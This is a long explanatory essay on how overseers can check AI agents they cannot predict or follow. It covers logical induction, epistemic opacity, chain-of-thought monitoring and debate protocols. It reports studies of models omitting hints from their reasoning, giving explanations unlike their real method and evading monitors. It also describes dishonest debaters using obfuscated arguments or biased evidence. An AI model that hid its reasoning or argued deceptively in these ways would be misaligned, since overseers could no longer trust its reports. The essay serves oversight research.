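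A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. If the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share every day and, once the proof appears, make 50 cents a day forever. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy takes polynomial time to compute can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for one.

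"Logical Induction" includes a result about programs that the reasoner hasn't yet run. Suppose a program takes a number n as input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. The only way to prove it for a particular input is to run the program, which takes much longer as n grows. On input 1,000, it might run for a million days. For large enough n, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, long before the program finishes.

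If the price of this statement kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish and collect a dollar. Repeating this would exploit the market, so the price can fall that low only a limited number of times. The inductor may still be unable to predict which of the three numbers will appear, much as the chess spectator can't name the move. Similarly, if digits far along in the expansion of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

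Under certain conditions, such a reasoner is also *well calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true. The conditions are needed because statements can be correlated. If a billion statements all depend on one hard-to-predict digit, 50% is the right probability for each, but either all of them will be true or none will. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove calibration only for sequences in which the share of true statements converges, or in which the reasoner gets good feedback on earlier statements.

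This shows that a reasoner with limited computation can have justified expectations about computations it has not run, so lacking the time to run an agent's program doesn't by itself prevent an overseer from predicting what the agent will do. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the proof sets no limit on how long that is. A logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes first. If an agent behaves well a million times and then causes a disaster, an inductor that was nearly certain of good behaviour each time has still met the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical", partly because it uses resources inefficiently. It also works only with statements in a formal language, so, like proof-carrying code, it would need an exact definition of harm.

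### When the overseer does not know the goal

Predicting outcomes helps an overseer only as far as the overseer knows the agent's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote the rules it used to score positions. An overseer usually has to infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues show how much a mistake about the goal can matter in a new environment.

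Greater capability doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that an agent has the intended goal, and any other goal would lead to a bad result. If the agent achieves its goal 80% of the time, whatever the goal is, the chance of the intended result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If the agent achieves its goal 99% of the time, this rises to about 89%, but further improvement can't raise it above 90%. The chance that the agent achieves an unintended goal also rises, from 8% to nearly 10%.

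We can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its final goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, money or information, so we might expect a capable agent to seek these whatever it wants. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. People can use predictions like these as warnings about a whole class of agents, but the predictions rest on general arguments about goals and are too coarse to help an overseer decide whether to approve a particular payment.

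An overseer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its side effects. Yampolskiy points out that there are many ways to reach any desired state of the world, most of which have bad side effects. An overseer who knows that a delivery agent wants to finish by noon can predict that the parcels will arrive on time, but not whether the van will speed past a school on the way. To predict that from the agent's goals, the overseer would also have to know how much the agent cares about driving safely.

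## Following reasoning step by step, and when it becomes impossible

An overseer who cannot predict an agent's decision can wait for the decision and then go through the reasoning behind it. According to step (4) of the argument, this also fails when the reasoning exceeds the overseer's computational budget. Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem with computer simulations, because scientists rely on the results even though nobody has gone through the calculations.

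### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this problem *epistemic opacity*. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives two definitions:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an observer at a given time if the observer does not know all its epistemically relevant elements at that time.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to an observer if the observer's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

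An element is "epistemically relevant", roughly, if it matters to whether the result is justified. Relevance can vary between observers, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include.

Only the first definition mentions a time, but essential opacity can also change over time. Humphreys accepts that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that only a computer can now solve. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a deadline, and this version matters most to an overseer. Under it, a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time to make it.

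### A sum, a weather forecast and a language model's answer

Suppose a clerk has to confirm the total of 10,000 invoices. At one addition a second, this takes just under three hours. If the clerk has only ten minutes, the sum is opaque at the deadline, but it isn't essentially opaque because the clerk could finish it by the end of the day. A sum of ten billion numbers would take one clerk more than 300 years, but a thousand clerks sharing the work could finish in about four months. So a process can be essentially opaque to a person without being so to an organisation.

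Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into 10 million boxes and calculates five quantities in each, such as temperature and pressure, at 1,000 successive moments. A clerk who checked one result a second would need about 1,600 years to check all 50 billion. Humphreys writes that most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. But a meteorologist can explain what each quantity is and why the model calculates it the way it does.

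A language model's answer is harder to follow. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (numbers set by training) performs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A clerk doing one per second would need over 6,000 years to finish, and would then know only that the arithmetic was right. Nobody chose most of the parameters individually, and there may be no simple account of what any one of them does.

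### Three obstacles to following

People who say that nobody can follow a computation may mean that it has too many steps. The route planner's trace, for example, has 85 million simple lines. More reviewers can help here, and so can a program that checks the lines.

They may also mean that the individual steps make no sense to them. If a line of the trace multiplies 0.0173 by −2.41, the clerk can confirm the product without knowing whether these were the right numbers to multiply. Adding more clerks wouldn't help, because someone has to work out what the numbers represent. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes a related distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Solving one problem doesn't necessarily solve the other.

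A third obstacle is that someone can know every step of a calculation without understanding why it led to its result. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked all the relevant details of a simulation's calculations. She may know that one variable was above 0.8 and two others were each above 0.1 at one step, and that the first was above 1 at the next, without seeing that the earlier values are the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. Beisbart's other example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose rules are very simple but whose outcomes are hard to understand.

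Susan has followed the simulation in the sense used here, which is enough to establish that the program calculated its result correctly. An overseer needs more than this to know how an agent would act in a different situation.

Beisbart concludes that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. In one of his examples, a climate model predicted a 0.44-metre rise in average sea level between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why the model gave this figure if they know its equations and starting conditions and have checked that the program solves the equations well. But they find it extremely hard to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

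Beisbart also thinks it is unclear which elements Humphreys counts as relevant. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, scientists can know the result of each. They cannot know the result of every individual addition, because there are far too many, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant.

One objection to Beisbart's broader definition is that it relies on the ordinary meaning of "opaque", which need not matter to a theory of simulations. Beisbart replies that a technical definition should stay close to the ordinary word, because otherwise people slip back into the ordinary meaning without noticing. This is reasonable as a point about the word, but overseers still benefit from distinguishing the three obstacles because they have different remedies.

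### Degrees of opacity, and where it comes from

San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees and that experts can reduce it. His example is a pendulum of length L that makes an angle θ with the vertical. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, the pendulum's motion follows the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

The usual approach is to solve this numerically on a computer, which takes many small steps. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so a physicist can replace one with the other. If the pendulum starts at rest at the angle θ₀, the simpler equation has the solution

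θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

Anyone with some knowledge of calculus can follow this derivation. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has made an opaque process transparent.

San Pedro discusses the objection that the physicist has replaced the simulation instead of making it easier to follow. He answers that choosing and simplifying a model is part of simulation in the broad sense. But the simplified model is accurate only for small angles. At 10 degrees, θ and sin θ differ by about 0.5%, whereas at 90 degrees θ is 57% larger. Similarly, an agent's simplified account of its reasoning may be easy to follow but leave out the conditions under which the reasoning fails. San Pedro also considers the objection that expert knowledge may be opaque, in which case the simplification only moves the opacity elsewhere.

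These accounts all connect opacity with what an observer can know. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado 2021), however, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from an observer's limitations and is not affected by changes in them. If this is right, making an overseer smarter or faster would not always help.

Greif treats opacity as a relation between a process and an observer with particular means of access to it. One objection is that opacity sometimes seems to belong to the system itself. If a computer overwrites its intermediate results and keeps no copy of its inputs, an observer may be unable to recover the steps afterwards, however intelligent they are. But someone who had recorded the steps as they happened would know them. The practical question for an overseer is whether changing the system or the observer would help more, and in this case changing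 the system would.

Software engineers can sometimes make such a change. Julian Newman argues in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* (2016) that opacity in simulations comes from poor engineering, not human limitations. Well-designed programs consist of separate modules, which makes errors easier to find. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it hides the details of one part of a program from people working on another. Modules also do little to help someone with 50 billion results to check.

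### Trusting a method without following it

Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can follow most simulations, but deny that this makes the results untrustworthy. They restate Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to observers who can neither access nor survey all the steps of its justification. Access and survey can fail separately, since a computer may discard its steps before anyone reads them, or save more than anyone can check.

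Their solution, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Durán and Formanek therefore hold that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They give four sources of evidence for reliability:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world
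- agreement between different models of the same thing
- the past successes and failures of the methods it uses
- expert knowledge

This directly challenges premise (5), that checking requires predicting or following. People already rely on methods they cannot follow when they take a doctor's advice. In a comment on Schliesser's June essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that relying on a language model is often opaque in the same way as relying on a human expert. Another commenter replies that we have far less experience with AI than with people, and that users often expect to manage without anything like peer review.

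A good test score is not enough to establish reliability. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), which extends the theory to machine learning, discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to label people as criminals or non-criminals from their identity photographs. It was right about 95% of the time on their data. Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing its verdicts, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not show. Evidence of reliability must therefore also cover whether the method makes scientific sense and has survived other researchers' criticism. Durán leaves open how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict.

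Durán and Formanek also require reasons to think the tests themselves are reliable. Those reasons may depend on other methods that need support in turn. Durán and Formanek write that they cannot say where this chain ends.

Durán reports an objection from Humphreys that is more serious for oversight. A method can be right almost every time and still make rare errors that do great harm. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 payments without a disaster. If future payments are like past ones and disasters are independent of each other, we can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An agent that makes a million payments a year could still cause up to about 300 disasters a year at that rate. If the agent behaves differently in new situations, its record justifies even less confidence. Durán has proposed further conditions meant to deal with this problem.

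Smart, James and colleagues object that reliability is sometimes the wrong kind of justification. They argue that when using a model needs a moral justification, people must also put robust human processes around its outputs. For example, someone refused a loan may be owed a reason they can contest, even if the model is usually right.

### Learning from failures

A method's record improves when people find out why it failed and correct the fault. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors. Investigators could identify inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and missing safety mechanisms.

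Schliesser argues that language models make such investigations harder. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators reconstruct the causes from the wreckage and flight recorders. When a process that includes a language model fails, they may be able to show that the model's output contributed, but not which instructions or internal states produced that output. Schliesser says language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

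An earlier essay, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026), draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's comment that AI tools often give an answer without a good indication of how confident they are in it. Schliesser adds that an answer without surveyable steps is fragile, because at the research frontier someone very skilled has to check it. The same concern applies to machine-written proofs, such as the one OpenAI claimed for the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026.

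### A written chain of thought as a trace

A language model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer, is the closest thing it has to a record of how it reached its answer. It is far shorter than the computation behind it and is usually in ordinary language. If it showed the real grounds for a decision, it would be the kind of shortcut that premise (3) rules out.

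A commenter on Schliesser's June essay gives an example of how following a model's reasoning can help. A language model was checking stories for explicit sex and passed some that only implied attraction between the characters. Its chain of thought showed that it had identified the attraction but had no instruction to reject it. If the user wanted to exclude romance, they had to say so in the instructions. They could test this explanation by making that change and running the model again.

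A chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's computation. The text is part of that computation, because each new token depends on the text before it. But it doesn't explain the billions of operations that produce each token, and the model can use information that never appears in it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, an overseer who found every written step convincing would still have missed that the hint changed the answer.

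A model's explanation can also be clear and correct yet describe a method that the model did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the total, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it was not a chain of thought that led to the answer, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation.

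Monitoring a model's reasoning may work better on harder tasks, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down but may need written steps to solve a long problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor unless they had substantial help. A chain of thought may therefore reveal a complicated plan even if it is a poor record of small influences on an answer.

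Researchers call a model's reasoning *monitorable* if someone reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. This doesn't require a complete trace, since one sentence revealing an intention to steal may be enough. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that most of the leading models they tested were fairly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, the training that rewards models for successful results, had not made monitoring much harder at the scale then in use. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of earlier models. Overseers therefore cannot assume that a result for one generation of models will hold for the next.

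Even a faithful chain of thought can be too long for an overseer to read when an agent works for days, and anyone who reads only part of it may miss the step that matters. Developers can use another language model to read the rest, but the overseer cannot follow that model's computation either. In the March essay, Schliesser describes the same difficulty in government. Rulers who could not survey a whole population appointed officials to do it, and then needed ways to monitor the officials.

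## Checking an answer without finding it: certificates, interactive proofs and debate

Premise (5) is that checking a decision requires predicting it or following it. The clerk who adds up the length of a route does neither, but a defender of the premise could reply that this case is easy. Overseers often care about harder claims, such as the claim that no better plan exists. Complexity theorists have studied how a weak checker can test such claims when a stronger, possibly dishonest party makes them.

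### Certificates

A hospital has an agent draw up next month's nursing roster. The rules limit night shifts, set rest days and require a senior nurse on every ward. The agent reports that 30 nurses are enough and supplies a roster for 30. The head nurse checks it in an hour and finds every shift covered and no rule broken. The roster is a *certificate*, extra information that lets someone check an answer with far less work than it took to find.

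The evidence that defines the class NP is a certificate of this kind. More exactly, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a checking method V that works as follows for every input x:

- If the right answer is "yes", some certificate w makes V accept.
- If the right answer is "no", V rejects every certificate.

The length of w and the running time of V must both stay within a fixed power of the length of x.

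Now the hospital asks whether 29 nurses would be enough, and the agent answers "no". As with the claim that no route is shorter, no single example can prove this answer. Sometimes a short argument can. If the month has 600 shifts and nobody may work more than 20, then 29 nurses can cover at most 580. But if the obstacle is how the rules on nights and rest days interact, the only known proof may be a list of billions of failed attempts. Most complexity theorists believe that some true claims of this kind have no short certificate. This conjecture, written NP ≠ coNP, has not been proved.

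### Questioning a prover

An *interactive proof* replaces the certificate with a conversation. A powerful prover, which may be lying, tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that depend on coin tosses. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier rejects a false one with high probability, whatever the prover answers. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, as did László Babai independently.

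A man who can't tell red from green can use this method to check a friend's claim that two pencils, which look the same to him, differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. The friend will always be right if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

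Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows how much this kind of questioning can check. It covers every problem that a computer can solve with limited memory (at most a fixed power of the input's length), however long the computer takes. A verifier with polynomial time can check the answer to any of these problems by questioning a powerful enough prover, even if the answer has no short certificate. The hospital's second question is one of these problems, because a computer could try every roster for 29 nurses one at a time and reuse the same memory.

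Shamir's proof turns a computation into claims about polynomials, such as 3x² + 5x. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less are equal for at most 100 values of x. If the prover supplies a false polynomial and the verifier picks a value of x at random from a billion possibilities, the false polynomial almost certainly gives the wrong result at that value. The verifier can't yet tell that the result is wrong, so the prover has to defend it with another, simpler polynomial. One false claim almost always leads to another, until the claim is simple enough for the verifier to check alone.

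The PCP theorem is a related result about written proofs. A prover can rewrite the certificate for any NP problem in a longer form, in which any attempt to support a false claim produces errors in many places. A verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a reasonable chance of finding an error, and can repeat the test to become more certain.

These theorems refute premise (5) as a general rule. The verifier establishes that a claim is true without predicting the answer or repeating the computation that produced it. The prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time, but in later *doubly-efficient* proofs, which cover many computations, the prover needs only polynomial time.

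A defender of the premise can still object that the theorems don't cover the decisions people worry about. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain that the theorems apply only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Shamir's method needs the program behind an answer in order to turn it into polynomials, and nobody has the program behind a person's judgement that a contract is fair. Theorists represent such a judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. When computations can consult an oracle, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem no longer hold in general. One way around this problem is to add a second AI system that argues against the first.

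### Halving a disagreement

A calculation starts with the number 7 and doubles it eight times, keeping only the last two digits each time. One AI system, the proposer, reports that the final number is 92, and another, the critic, reports 72. The judge asks both for the number halfway through the disputed steps, and repeats this until only one disputed step is left.

| The judge asks for the number after | Proposer | Critic | Still in dispute |
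|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 12 | 12 | Steps 5 to 8 |
| 6 steps | 48 | 68 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 5 steps | 24 | 34 | Step 5 |

Both agree that the number after four steps is 12. The judge doubles it, gets 24 and rules for the proposer. The critic's other steps are all correct (34, 68, 36, 72), so a judge who had checked one step at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

The same procedure works for a computation of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) steps. A person who did one step a second would need about 35,000 years to repeat it. Halving the disputed stretch 40 times leaves a single step, which the judge can do in a second. The judge never sees most of the other steps and could not have predicted the result.

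This procedure depends on several assumptions:

- At least one debater is honest and can work out the correct state at every halfway point. If both report the same wrong result, they have no disagreement to halve.
- The debaters and the judge agree on the starting point and on exact rules for each step.
- The state of the computation is short enough to write down and compare.
- No step involves chance. Otherwise a dishonest debater could report 40 coin tosses that all came up heads. Each toss is believable, but the whole run is not.
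- The judge does the last step correctly.

### The 2018 proposal

The halving procedure is one example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most useful true information, and each system learns to win the debate.

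Debate suits claims that no better option exists. In one example about where to go on holiday, the proposer suggests Alaska and the critic replies with Bali. The proposer points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the critic answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every place in the world, because a good enough critic will name a better place than Alaska if one exists. The proposer can therefore win only by starting with the best place.

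Irving and colleagues write a two-move debate as a formula, in which H is the judge's verdict on a question q:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = "yes"

Here x is the proposer's statement and y is the critic's reply. An NP problem has only the "there is" part. Each further move adds another quantifier, and Irving and colleagues show that debates of polynomial length can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. The judge needs only polynomial time, but there is no limit on the computation the debaters may need.

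By Shamir's theorem, one prover is enough for problems in PSPACE. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that the debate theorem also holds when the computation consults an oracle, while Shamir's doesn't. Adding a second debater can therefore extend the method to human judgement, which can be modelled as an oracle.

Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies for debates between real systems. Their hopes for such debates depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

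### Lies that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a dishonest debater wins even though the opponent knows the claim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The critic can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The proposer then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the critic would have to find out where a factor lies. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for numbers of this size, and much of the encryption on the internet depends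 on this difficulty.

The proposer divides whichever range the critic picks into ten again. A critic who guesses will almost certainly reach a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will rule for the proposer. The proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either, so this trick works even if the proposer is no more capable than the critic.

In this example, the critic could show the judge the fast test instead. But in other debates, a critic might know a conclusion is false without having an argument the judge can check. The halving procedure avoids this problem only because an honest debater can run the whole computation and so knows which half contains the error. In the 2018 theorem, debaters with unlimited computation can factor the number.

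### Writing out every step

One solution is the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the proposer must write out a complete trace in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic either accepts the trace or names one faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. The proposer can no longer use the trick with the ranges, because it would have to write a line for each of about 10^300 possible factors.

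The main example is a language model that drafts a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts cannot read every draft closely enough to train the model. With this protocol, a person would see only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The main assumption is that the model can write a step-by-step trace that people could check in full given enough time, though the debate itself needs only a constant number of human judgements however long the trace is. The result doesn't cover decisions whose grounds the model can't put into such steps.

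This also partly answers the worry that using one language model to read another's reasoning means trusting a computation nobody can follow. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic's objection, because they can look at the disputed step themselves. But if the critic raises no objection, the judge has to assume that the critic searched the trace properly.

The protocol can also handle steps that involve chance. At each step, the proposer states the probability that the next bit is 1. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. If the stated probability is 0.3 and the contributions are 0.62 and 0.91, the sum is 1.53 and the fractional part is 0.53. This is more than 0.3, so the next bit is 0. The result is random as long as one side is honest, so a dishonest proposer can no longer invent 40 heads in a row. If the critic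 disputes a stated probability, the judge estimates it by sampling that step many times. The number of samples depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in these probabilities, but not on the length of the trace.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Complete traces can take a great deal of work to produce. For a large piece of software, the proposer would have to document how and why every part works. *Prover-estimator debate* (2025) again lets the proposer divide a claim into subclaims, as in the prime-number example, but gives the critic an easier task.

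The critic now gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The proposer then chooses one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until the judge can answer the remaining question directly. The proposer gains points in proportion to the critic's errors, but only if it correctly identifies their direction. It also gains points at the start if its answer agrees with the critic's estimate.

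In the prime-number example, suppose one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. The critic gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, which is only ten percentage points too low for the nine that are true. If the proposer divides one of these claims into ten again, the critic can give each new claim a 99% chance, which is probably only one point too low. The proposer therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it cannot find.

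However, a dishonest critic can use the same method against a true claim. Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, and all of them are. The critic can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. On this account, each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, which is only 10 percentage points too low, but the conclusion has no chance of being true.

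For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest proposer's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. The argument above has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion certain to change. Their example of a stable argument concludes that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

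A proposer that has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims can win honestly against any critic. If the proposer is dishonest, some critic with only moderately more computation can keep the proposer's expected gains low, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. A true claim can therefore be rejected if the argument for it is unstable.

The bound on the critic's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments with only a few subclaims per round. The guarantee against dishonest proposers also holds only on average over many questions. It gives AI systems a reason to learn to answer correctly, but doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate.

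An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. The July 2026 version corrects this.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study *debate query complexity*, their term for the number of bits of a debate and its input that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In their method, the proposer again writes out the whole computation, this time as the output of every gate in a circuit.

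The critic names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit of a million gates, naming one takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. The judge reads these 20 bits, the gate's two inputs and its output, 23 bits in all. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to essentially every problem that an efficient judge can settle by debate. The proposer also writes out the judge's own calculation, and the critic looks for a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge must read then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

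No method can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on each of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits.

For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. The paper gives this minimum as the figure for any problem, however complex. If the judge's full calculation would take a circuit of a trillion gates, the judge may need to read up to 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny, but they count single zeros and ones in a formal transcript, and one English sentence stored as text takes several hundred. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which rules out obfuscated arguments. It is still unknown whether the logarithmic bound holds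 when their computing power is limited.

### Letting the critic choose at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for debaters with limited computation. It handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but has simpler rules and a stronger guarantee.

Suppose the proposer claims that most of the 99 published papers on a statistical method support it, and names 66 that do. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim, without knowing beforehand which ones are false.

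If the proposer had listed only 50 papers, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and the critic's chance of picking it might be only one in 50. To exclude such arguments, the protocol sets a limit before the debate on ρ, the argument's sensitivity to errors in its subclaims. The critic calculates ρ, and if it is above the limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the proposer has to defend it with further subclaims. At the end, the judge rules on a single subclaim.

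Li and colleagues prove that each run exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of catching the proposer. Three thousand human rulings are a lot for one question, but if every claim has 99 subclaims, checking every final question after five rounds would take about 9.5 billion.

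This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the critic may need a strategy designed for the particular proposer it faces. An honest proposer must still have a stable argument and be able to answer every subclaim in it.

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol for debates that divide claims in this way can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d rulings to find the flaw reliably. Doing better would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

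### One prover and spot checks

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of them honest. Chen and colleagues consider these assumptions unrealistic and look for a method with only one prover. No such method works for every computation that consults an oracle, a result they credit to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan and take as their starting point. For example, if the oracle is human judgement and the answer depends on every one of a million judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

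They avoid this obstacle by considering *robust* computations, whose results stay the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose a result can be wrong only if more than 1% of the judgements behind it are. If the result is wrong, a verifier who checks 300 of those judgements at random has a less than 5% chance of missing every error. The prover first has to send a checksum, a short code calculated from all its answers, to prevent it from changing them after it learns which ones the verifier wants to see.

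Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a computation more robust. But this method requires an exact description of the whole computation at the start, whereas a debater can decide how to divide up a claim during the debate.

### When the verdict is right but the impression is not

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater that also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage can win by choosing accurate evidence of the danger that also points to poor maintenance.

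They analyse a simple version of this in the doubly-efficient protocol for steps that involve chance. The rules have to tolerate small errors in the proposer's stated probabilities, because the proposer can only estimate them. The proposer can therefore make all of them slightly too high or slightly too low, depending on some hidden fact. If each shift is below a limit, it has almost no effect on who wins. But the information the shifts reveal about the hidden fact builds up over the debate, roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift.

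The theorem's constants limit the permitted shift to at most 1/2,400, so it guarantees a substantial leak only after millions of steps, far more than most written arguments contain. But a debater who writes in ordinary language has much more freedom, because it can choose which facts to mention, in what order, and how to describe them.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic also object when the proposer's errors are biased in one direction over many steps. If the claim is true, an unbiased proposer still wins at least three in five debates, while one whose bias is large enough to detect wins at most one in 150. The judge has to examine more steps to rule on such an objection. This type of objection detects only consistent bias, so it would not stop a debater from choosing its evidence selectively.

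### What the judge has to supply

The debate theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Under their various assumptions, they show that a short debate leads to the conclusion people would reach if they could go through every step of the question. If people systematically misjudge the small questions, the debate will reproduce their mistake.

Irving and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Since a debate explores only one line of argument, it might never reach the false belief that is misleading the judge. A majority vote among several judges might help, as long as they don't all share the belief. Some questions also require weighing many pieces of evidence, and it isn't clear that a debate about one piece will give the right answer.

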